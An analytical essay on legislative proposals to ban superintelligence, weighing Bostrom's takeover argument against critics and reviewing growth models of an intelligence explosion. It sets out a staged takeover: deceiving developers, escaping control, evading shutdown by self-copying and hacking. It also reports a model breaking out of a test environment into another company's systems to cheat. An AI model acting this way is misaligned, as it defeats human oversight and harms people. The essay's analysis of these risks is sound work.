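| UK bill, core ban | AI able to overpower or evade state authorities | Possibility; takeover, partly by definition; misalignment or human misuse |
| UK bill, accelerant offence | AI doing AI research with material autonomy | Possibility, speed and takeover; misalignment or human misuse |
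| UK bill, compute register | Supply of specialised computing power | Possibility, as a serious prospect |
| US bill, permanent ban | AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity | Possibility, misalignment, power-seeking and takeover; speed too if the ban stops AI near human level |
| US bill, pause | Training with 10^25 or more operations | None in full; serious harm from current or next models is enough |
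| UK kill switch amendment | AI security or operational emergency | None in full; people must still be able to shut systems down |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Growing ability of AI to do AI research | Speed, as a serious prospect |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models; reports after safety incidents | None in full; misalignment as something to watch for in existing models |
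| EU code of practice | Models with systemic risk, including loss of control | Misalignment and power-seeking, as possibilities to assess |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | None in advance; the government must prove the danger of each model |

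## Whether superintelligence is possible and what power it would give

Superintelligent machines do not exist yet and cannot be tested, so the case for the possibility and takeover premises is mostly conceptual. Bostrom's version starts with evolution. If an undirected process produced human intelligence, engineers working toward it deliberately should be able to produce it too. This shows that general intelligence is physically possible, though not how hard it is to build. Evolution may have needed enormous luck to produce it, and planets where it never evolved have no observers to record the failure.

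Superintelligence requires a further step, from human level to far above it. Bostrom argues that people started a technological civilisation about as soon as they were clever enough to, so they are probably closer to the minimum intelligence needed than to the maximum possible. He therefore expects no natural stopping point at human level, and compares progress in AI to a train that "might not pause or even decelerate at Humanville Station".

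*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists the sceptical view that intelligence has a ceiling and people are already near it. That would be a strange coincidence, because a human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on food, while a computer has neither limit. The paper also lists the view that some key element of thinking, such as creativity or common sense, is too mysterious for anyone to build. This objection is weaker than it used to be, because developers now train a large network and find out afterwards what it can do, instead of building in abilities one at a time. In May 2026 one such system disproved a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946.

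### Five routes

Bostrom describes five ways to reach superintelligence. The most obvious is machine intelligence, software that people write or train. Another is whole brain emulation, in which scientists scan a brain in fine detail and run a simulation of it on a computer. Emulation would need very good scanning and very powerful computers, but no theory of how thinking works.

Biological enhancement would increase the intelligence of people rather than machines. Bostrom estimated that selecting the most promising of 10 embryos could raise a child's IQ by about 12 points, and selecting from 100 could raise it by 19. Repeating the selection over several generations of embryos in a laboratory might add more than 100 points. But the children would have to grow up, and Bostrom expected little effect on society before the middle of the century.

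Bostrom was more doubtful about brain-computer interfaces, because surgery is risky and the eye already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second. The bottleneck is how fast the brain can make sense of what it receives. Removing it would mean replacing most of the brain with a computer, which would amount to building an AI and surgically implanting it. His last route is to improve the networks and organisations that connect people with one another and with software, until together they can think far better than any present institution.

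Having several routes was meant to strengthen the case, because if one is blocked another may be open. If three independent routes each had a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But the routes aren't really independent, because emulation and AI both need powerful computers and progress on one helps the other. In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on his book, Bostrom predicts that AI will probably come first even if emulation advances quickly, since a partly emulated brain would already give AI researchers something to copy.

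The five routes also support a weaker claim than the superintelligence argument needs. They make it likely that something will eventually be much more intelligent than present-day people, but the possibility premise is about AI and methods now in view. Embryo selection contributes to that only indirectly. Bostrom suggests that enhanced people might be able to build machine intelligence even if present-day people could not.

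Today's proposals for a ban nearly all assume the machine route, and specifically that companies will train very large models in very large data centres. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, has proposed a treaty that inspectors would enforce partly by looking for such data centres in satellite images. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion, that a data centre might equally be streaming films or processing shopping orders. Satellite images alone probably can't show what a building is for, but records of who bought specialised AI chips would help a good deal, and the British bill's compute register would collect them.

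A bigger difficulty for a ban is that Bostrom lists many routes to superintelligence, and the more there are, the more of them a rule about data centres will miss. If someone found a method closer to the brain's, which runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, there might be no large data centre for the satellites to detect. The many routes therefore support the possibility premise but weaken the policy premise, at least for rules based on counting chips.

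### Speed, numbers and quality

One kind of superintelligence, which Bostrom calls a *speed superintelligence*, does what a human mind does, only much faster. He calculates that an emulated brain running at 10,000 times normal speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that at a million times normal speed it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day. But the outside world would not speed up. At the higher speed, a delivery that took one day would seem to take more than 2,000 years, so thinking faster would help much less with physical projects such as building an army.

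A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together. It is best at tasks that divide into parts, and one can improve it by adding minds or organising them better. How much the extra minds help is less clear. In a comment on *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes from an online reading group on the book, one reader counted significant advances in science and technology. The reader estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much. Another reader replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries. Either way, a million artificial researchers might achieve much less than a million times what one does. They would still have some advantages over a million human researchers, since copies of a program can share goals and perhaps memories.

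A *quality superintelligence* can think thoughts that people in practice cannot, just as people can do mathematics that no chimpanzee could do in any amount of time. This form is the hardest to imagine. It is also the most important for the takeover premise, because governments have some experience of resisting large numbers of hostile people but none of resisting something that exceeds human intelligence as far as humans exceed chimpanzees.

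Bostrom thinks that any of the three forms could eventually build the others. He is also confident that digital minds have far more potential than biological ones. Electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and send signals to one another about two million times faster. These differences make it hard to believe that the human brain is anywhere near the physical limit, although a computer would not necessarily think ten million times faster, since a single thought may take a huge number of operations.

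### How a takeover would go

Bostrom's account of takeover depends on what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A system that had one, and used it, could become the only power that mattered. The chapter summary in *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives six skills that would help a system to get there:

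- improving its own intelligence
- planning for distant goals and overcoming opposition
- manipulating people
- hacking
- developing new technology, including weapons
- making money

Bostrom calls these superpowers. A system has one only if its skill substantially exceeds the combined abilities of everyone else in the world. A program that hacks better than any single person doesn't qualify if all the world's security teams, with their own software, can keep it out. A system doesn't need to start with all six, because one that was good enough at AI research could use that skill to give itself the rest.

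The takeover has four stages. Researchers build a system that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself. Eventually the system does most of this work, and its abilities grow very quickly. It then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, behaving as its developers want, and escaping their control if it needs to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove the opposition.

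How fast the second stage goes depends on the mathematics of self-improvement. The secret stage matters most for regulators. If a system with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough to win, then good behaviour in a weak system is poor evidence about a strong one, and a government that waits for a clear warning may wait too long. This also makes the story hard to test, because when a sceptic points to years of good behaviour, a believer can reply that the theory predicts it. However, if the story is right, systems on the way to superintelligence should sometimes try to deceive people before they are good at it, and get caught.

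For the last stage, Bostrom argues that a patient and careful actor with no opponents could eventually spread over much of the accessible universe with abilities no greater than humanity's own. If he is right, nearly all the difficulty of a takeover lies in getting rid of opponents, and the takeover premise is mainly a claim about whether a superintelligence could defeat them.

### Mueller's three fallacies

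Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that AGI is an illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance. In an earlier version, which the Internet Governance Project introduced in *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024), he attributes three connected fallacies to doomsday scenarios: that a machine could have general intelligence, that it would have humanlike desires, and that superior calculation would bring unlimited control over resources and institutions.

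Mueller argues that the idea of a machine with general intelligence like a human's is fundamentally flawed. Kaplan agrees, and calls intelligence a subjective judgement like "beauty" or "virtue". Some researchers, however, now argue in a *Nature* commentary that AGI has already arrived, because large language models have enough breadth and depth by the standard people apply to one another. Salvaggio (2026) discusses the commentary in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, and thinks its claim works only "if we squint".

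The dispute over the word matters little. A system that could break into any bank and persuade any minister would be dangerous even if every philosopher agreed that it was not intelligent. The British bill defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state, so Mueller's point about general intelligence does not affect that definition. His point is a stronger objection to the American bill, which relies on a comparison with human performance in "most domains or tasks".

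The charge of anthropomorphism is that people imagine machines with their own desires, above all the desire to stay alive. Kaplan believes that a superintelligent AI would do nothing until somebody gave it an instruction. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. After escaping, it finished its assigned task and reported the results. Kaplan takes this to show that it had no goals of its own.

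This is a fair reply to science fiction but a weak one to Bostrom, whose argument needs no humanlike desires, only a system that chooses harmful means to an end someone gave it. A system breaking into another company to do well on a test looks like a small example of that. Kaplan could say that nobody should be surprised, because the company testing the system had switched off the safeguards and asked for hacking. But Bostrom's worry was always that a system would pursue its assigned goal by methods its owners hadn't thought of.

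Mueller's objection that calculation is not all-powerful is the best of the three. However well a system calculates, it still needs factories, electricity and people who do as it asks, and many descriptions of superintelligence don't explain how it would get them. Bostrom describes some ways, including money and manipulation, so the objection isn't decisive, but defenders of the scenario still have to argue that intelligence would lead to power.

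Mueller also worries that the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws attention and resources away from the concrete risks of particular applications. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, looked for evidence of this and found little. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, roughly the opposite of what one would expect if this were happening.

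### Intelligence and power

Bostrom uses human history to argue that intelligence leads to power. He observes that a fairly small change in our ancestors' brains gave one species control of the planet. In a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis replied that a much larger growth in brains before humans appeared brought no such control. Bostrom says that a superintelligence would be to a person as a person is to a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant to a mouse.

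Davis is right that power does not rise in step with intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today but far less power, and most of the difference comes from knowledge that later generations wrote down and passed on. But this supports the sceptic less than it seems to, because if accumulated culture is the source of human power, AI is well placed to use it, since developers train their models on a large part of everything people have written.

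The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more thorough attempt to separate intelligence from power in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power is what matters for the effects of AI. They see AI as another of the tools with which people have always increased their power, and argue that there is no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but deny that people must fall behind as a result.

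Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. In the first, greater ability gives AI systems power. In the second, those powerful systems escape control. Believers in superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to prevent the second by aligning the system. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first, with the methods engineers already use to stop complex systems from doing damage. They would give a program access only to what it needs for its task, use circuit breakers to stop it when it crosses a safety limit, and have auditors check it before and during use.

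An obvious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about people with AI is that it is true by definition. If a person and an AI are assessed together, every improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the person, even when the person contributes nothing, as happened in chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted teams of a human and a computer, which for years played better than computers alone. By about 2013, the human no longer improved the team's play. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think chess is unusual because it rewards speed. However, AlphaFold is also far better than people at predicting how proteins fold, a task that doesn't obviously reward speed in the same way.

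A minister who defers to an AI adviser on every decision has power only as long as the adviser is loyal. The claim that people using AI will keep pace with AI therefore assumes that some very capable systems will do what their users want, which contradicts the misalignment premise. A critic of the superintelligence argument can still make the claim, but it doesn't refute the takeover premise without a separate argument about alignment. In the contest Bostrom describes, a superintelligence faces everyone else combined, and they will have AI too. The claim therefore does refute a careless version of the takeover premise, in which one superintelligence confronts a world that has only present-day tools.

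Whether institutions would restrict what AI systems can reach depends partly on their incentives. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to drive most of this restriction, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. This is plausible for a bank but less so for armed forces that fear falling behind. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. That's a reasonable way to keep an essay short, but it excludes the institutions where a takeover would have to succeed.

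The focus on power also draws attention to the danger of human misuse, which the British bill's core ban would cover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists both takeover by AI and takeover by the people who control a superintelligence.

### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of persuading people to act against their own interest. They think both tasks have a high irreducible error, meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance, which no amount of intelligence can predict or control, and they suggest that trained people are already close to the limit.

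Both skills matter for takeover. An AI needs some idea of what its opponents will do to plan around them, and manipulating people is one of the six superpowers.

The prediction about forecasting still holds, but the margin is shrinking. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares language models with people on questions about future events, has found that the best models now beat the median member of the public. In 2026 they still trailed superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, by about 20%. That gap equals about one year of progress at recent rates, and the institute's trend line shows models matching superforecasters around the middle of 2027.

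AI could match trained forecasters without refuting the prediction, which is that it won't outperform teams of them using tools. Its scores after reaching parity will be more informative. If they level off near those of the superforecasters, the idea of irreducible error will look very plausible, but if they pass that level without slowing, it will look as mistaken as the claim that nobody could improve on human chess.

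It's unclear how much a superintelligence's ability to take over would depend on better forecasting. Unpredictability hinders a plotter as well as the authorities, so a low limit on forecasting accuracy would rule out any plan that requires a superintelligence to foresee every move for ten years. But people have seized power without being able to predict elections, and a plotter that can react much faster than its opponents needs less foresight than they do.

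The persuasion prediction is more doubtful. In a 2025 experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had some personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive side in about 64% of the debates that had a winner. The experiment doesn't test the prediction directly, because the human debaters had no special training and people risked nothing by changing their minds about a debate topic. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found the second weakness in earlier persuasion tests.

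Another 2025 experiment comes closer. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people to answer quiz questions while a persuader tried to steer them to a particular answer. The persuader was either a person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or a language model. The model succeeded more often. When it steered people towards wrong answers, they earned less money, so it was persuading them against their own interest, but it did so only by deceiving them about the quiz, and the sums were small.

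Chatbots have been linked to several suicides, and one may have encouraged a man who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases suggest that a chatbot can contribute to people doing terrible harm to themselves or others. They can't show that a chatbot is more effective at this than a trained manipulator, because nobody knows how the same people would have responded to a trained manipulator.

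The prediction has not been refuted as stated, since nobody has tested AI against professional fraudsters with people's savings at stake. But the reason behind it, that ordinary human persuaders are close to the limit of persuasiveness, now looks doubtful. This matters because Narayanan and Kapoor say that control will be much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". Results from a quiz don't show that AI could take over the world through persuasion, but an escaping system would not have to persuade the average person. It could approach thousands of people at almost no cost and would need only a few to agree.

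### Would people get a chance to stop it?

Many critics accept for the sake of argument that a hostile superintelligence could exist, and reply that people would have several chances to stop it first. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, and reconstruct it like this:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include the decision to build it, giving up control of the resources it needs, a fully automated economy, its access to weapons of mass destruction, and the possibility of shutting it down.
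3. At every checkpoint people have an opportunity to intervene.

Therefore people can prevent the threat by making the right decisions.

The argument has a good deal of intuitive force. Critics writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 observed that a superintelligence would depend on people for chips and electricity, and so would have reason to preserve them, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a murderous AI and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from malicious people using AI.)

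If each of five checkpoints had an independent 50% chance of stopping the system, the chance that at least one would stop it would be about 97%. But the secret preparation Bostrom describes is a reason to think the checkpoints are not independent, because a system that could convince its developers it was safe would probably get through several of them with the same deception.

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, think the checkpoints after the system exists are weak. They argue that a superintelligence could make its own money on financial markets and gain access to weapons by hacking. It could also copy itself to many places before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that turning it off would be disastrous.

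This reply relies heavily on Bostrom's definition, which covers planning and persuasion, so his superintelligence would be expected to outwit people. But being better than people at hacking does not guarantee that a target has an exploitable flaw, and a model that needs a building full of specialised chips can't avoid detection by running on a laptop. A dangerous system that falls well short of Bostrom's definition might well fail at one of the later steps of a takeover. The takeover premise is therefore more secure for a full superintelligence than for the systems just before it, and the time between the two depends on the speed premise.

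Swoboda and colleagues are more hopeful about the checkpoint before anyone builds the system, but they see two problems. First, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous. This is hard because new models show unpredicted abilities, and methods for looking inside them can give plausible but misleading explanations. Second, people would have to cooperate. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, and Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies which would not stop then will do so when they have more money to lose.

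The failure of the pause is weaker evidence than they suggest. The letter asked companies to stop because of what later systems might do, and a company could refuse that request and still stop if its own tests found something alarming. Competition would discourage stopping in both cases, but in the second the company would have its own evidence of a problem.

Even if all the premises are true, the argument shows only that people *could* prevent a takeover, and few advocates of regulation deny this. Most are trying to persuade governments to use the first checkpoint. Swoboda and colleagues quote Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer, "don't build one", as the shortest version of the argument. Sobel and Sanders want to make that advice law, though Pinker meant it as a reason not to worry.

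## Growth models and simulations of an intelligence explosion

The speed premise is about how much time people would have to decide whether to build a superintelligence. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes minutes, hours or days. Parliaments usually need much longer than that to pass a law, often more than a year. Nobody can observe a takeoff before it happens, so much of the evidence about its speed comes from mathematical models of whether progress accelerates when AI does AI research.

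### From Bostrom's ratio to a growth equation

In Bostrom's formula, the rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Suppose the system supplies all the optimization power itself, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, and every doubling takes the same time. If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, each doubling takes less time than the last. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system gains only a fixed amount of intelligence each year. The formula is compatible with almost any outcome unless one specifies how recalcitrance changes.

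Economists have a more specific version, which goes back to a 1995 model of research by Charles Jones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning roughly how much useful work it gets out of a given stock of chips, and let *R* be research effort. Then

growth rate of *A* = δ × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β).

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the rate of improvement takes four times the effort. The exponent β represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times better improves at half the rate for the same effort.

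While people do the research, *R* depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, better software means that the same chips can run more AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. Substituting *A* for *R* gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β).

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β) = 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the two values are swapped, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

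In the accelerating case, the doubling times shrink steadily enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If the first takes six months, all of them together take about seven and a half years, after which the software would be infinitely good under the equation. No real program can be infinitely good, so the equation must fail before then. For instance, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only become twice as efficient. In the slowing case, progress never stops, and *A* eventually grows roughly as the tenth power of time. That is slower than exponential growth but far from stagnation, and it can't continue forever either.

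Over the few years that matter to a legislator, the accelerating and slowing cases differ less than one might expect. If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold improvement (ten doublings) takes about 3.7 years in the accelerating case and 7 years in the slowing one. If the first doubling takes one month, the figures are about 7 months and 14 months. A legislature can therefore have too little time to respond to a slowing process that starts fast, but several election cycles to respond to an accelerating one that starts slowly.

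Bostrom's takeoff of days is hard to get from returns this close to the threshold. Starting from a six-month doubling time, the accelerating case reaches a doubling time of one day only after about 75 doublings, when the software would be more than 10^22 times better than at the start. Its improvement would have to hit some physical limit long before that. A takeoff of days needs either much higher returns or an enormous jump in speed when AI takes over the research.

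Some jump in research labor is likely once AI can do all the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that soon after that point, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. How much this would speed up the first doubling depends on λ and on whether the extra researchers would have enough chips for their experiments.

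### Estimates of the returns

The condition for acceleration, λ > β, is the same as the condition that the ratio *r* = λ/β is above 1. This ratio is the return to software research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Nobody has to measure λ and β separately to estimate it. In a period of steady progress, the growth in effort just offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so

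*r* = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort.

If software doubles twice while the research workforce doubles once, *r* is 2.

Eth and Davidson measured software progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen. For training, it had halved about every 16 months for image recognition systems and about every 8 months for language models, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the latter. An informal analysis found that the cost of running a language model of a given quality halved every 3.6 months, but this figure also reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of about six months for both training and running. Progress seemed to outpace growth in the number of researchers, so they concluded that *r* is probably above 1.

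Other researchers have made similar estimates for particular fields. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, also at Forethought, published one, and Ege Erdil and colleagues published another. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covers several kinds of AI. Tadepalli compares these figures with a new estimate based mainly on the cost of running language models.

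| Estimate | Data | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson at Forethought | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

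The two worked cases above have returns of 1.2 and 0.83, the central estimates for computer vision (by Davidson and Houlden) and chess. Most of the ranges include 1, so they don't settle whether progress would accelerate. Ho and Whitfill found a software explosion hard to rule out, but thought the data on research effort and its results were very imperfect.

Estimates of the return depend on what counts as effort. Tadepalli counts staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year at the leading laboratories. But the laboratories' stock of chips also grew quickly, and if the extra experiments on those chips produced some of the progress, effort grew faster than headcount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts chips and staff together. It assumes that effort and efficiency both triple every year, which makes the return 1.

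Tadepalli also objects to the standard model because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a chip produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed AI workforce must cover more and more tasks. An explosion requires fast enough progress in both.

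Tadepalli's central estimate of the return is 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of each input, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli says explicitly that this share is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, and much of that evidence is poor. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the result. In the model, AI never takes over all the research, so the results don't cover that case.

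For a regulator who wants to prevent an explosion, Tadepalli suggests slowing gains in efficiency before gains in capability. If efficiency returns match the central estimate of *r* = 1.07, lowering them by about 6% would bring them down to the threshold of 1. But in the worked cases, this barely changes the next few years, so a regulator who wanted more time would have to lower *r* much further. Efficiency gains are also a problem for laws that use training compute as a trigger. If efficiency doubles every six months, a developer can match today's 10^26-FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP in about 20 months. If it doubles every month, this would take just over three months.

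### The compute bottleneck

In Tadepalli's model, AI researchers need chips only to think. In practice, they would also need chips to run experiments, and even brilliant researchers might spend most of their time waiting if a million of them shared one small computer.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour *L* and experimental compute *K* have equal weight and that σ is 0.5. The usual formula for research output then reduces to

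*R* = 1 ÷ (0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*).

With one unit of labour and one of the other input, research output is 1. If the other input stays fixed, ten times the labour raises output to 1.82 and a hundred times raises it to 1.98. Even an infinite number of AI researchers would only double output to 2, because the second term vanishes.

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights and σ below 1, it is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), so a σ of 0.83 allows a speed-up of about 32 times and a σ of 0.9 allows 512. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a value equivalent to 0.83 and gets a maximum of about 30 times. A bottleneck of this strength would rule out an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense of endless acceleration. The speed premise would remain plausible, because at 30 times the present pace, ten years of software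 progress would take four months.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries in this period. If companies responded by buying far more computing power per employee, the two inputs are probably easy to substitute for each other. The paper's 27 yearly observations gave a σ of 2.58, which implies no ceiling.

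Whitfill and Wu then re-estimated σ by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, because researchers may need to run experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models keep growing, so cheaper chips do not necessarily make such an experiment cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. In that case, human researchers could have started one without any help from AI.

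The data don't show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. (Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.) An error in the assumed ratio would affect the result only if the true ratio changed over the decade. The optimistic estimate also falls from 2.58 to 0.89 in one of their robustness checks, where they price compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold in their theory. With equal weights, it would still allow a speed-up of about 300 times. Whitfill and Wu are also co-authors of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, in which they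 call their earlier findings inconclusive.

Since then, the debate has mostly been about experiments. A reader of Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula that uses raw compute, but a weaker one if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments.

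Forethought replies to the bottleneck argument that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This is true for experiments of a fixed size, but according to Whitfill and Wu, it doesn't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because the same algorithms also make the frontier model more powerful. Learning more from small experiments would be a better way around the bottleneck. If results at a thousandth of the scale carried over reliably, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many experiments, and AI researchers might keep getting better at such extrapolation.

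Some evidence suggests that small experiments miss the most important algorithmic improvements. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale, according to Tadepalli. If the rest depends on ever-larger training runs, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have much less to discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that companies had no reason to look for improvements that worked without more chips, because they were buying more every year. A laboratory that could not buy more chips might look harder for such improvements.

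Models that hold hardware fixed also leave out some growth. Better AI brings in revenue, which developers spend on chips that make AI better still. This loop is slower than the software loop, but a model of software alone will understate progress over several years.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) makes a general case against the hypothesis that self-improving systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that the growth assumptions behind it don't have enough. He doubts those assumptions because ideas get harder to find, a single slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run out. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance,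 for example in chess.

The growth equation is most useful against the objection that ideas get harder to find. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, which seems to count against an intelligence explosion. But better crops don't increase the number of crop scientists, whereas better AI software lets a given stock of chips run more AI researchers. The evidence from other fields shows that β is positive, but not that it exceeds λ.

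The objection about slow steps is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that process, training would become only twice as efficient. Progress would spurt and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. A defender can reply that AI might well learn to do this, but that is a prediction about particular research tasks and doesn't follow from the feedback loop.

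An acceleration might also be limited to some skills. Faster code and mathematical proofs are easy to check automatically, so AI could improve very quickly at producing them while making ordinary progress at persuasion or military planning. This would count as an explosion in the software models, because the feedback loop needs only the skills that are useful for AI research, but the takeover premise requires many other skills.

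Thorstad is right that nobody has established the hypothesis, and estimates of *r* on both sides of 1 don't establish it. But a legislator doesn't need to believe the hypothesis to worry about speed. A thirtyfold acceleration that then ran into a compute bottleneck might fall short of the hypothesis and still leave regulators years behind. An undersupported hypothesis also isn't necessarily improbable, and governments insure against many things that nobody has shown to be likely.

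### Luuk's simulation

A superintelligence might still have to wait for experimental results. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that thinking cannot replace the experiments needed for discoveries about the physical world. Archimedes could not have worked out relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked two thousand years of other people's results.

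Luuk, who works at Pfizer, tests the argument with a simulated researcher. The researcher faces a list of hypotheses, many of them duds, and can test some only after confirming others. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best available hypothesis instead of choosing at random. Luuk mainly compares an ordinary researcher, with an intelligence of 0.1, to a superintelligent one, with an intelligence of 0.9. Luuk runs each of six scenarios 100 times and measures how long the researchers take to find everything they can.

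| Scenario | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge available, no added duds | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge available, many duds | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital, little knowledge | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorization steps | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical, little knowledge | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorization steps | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

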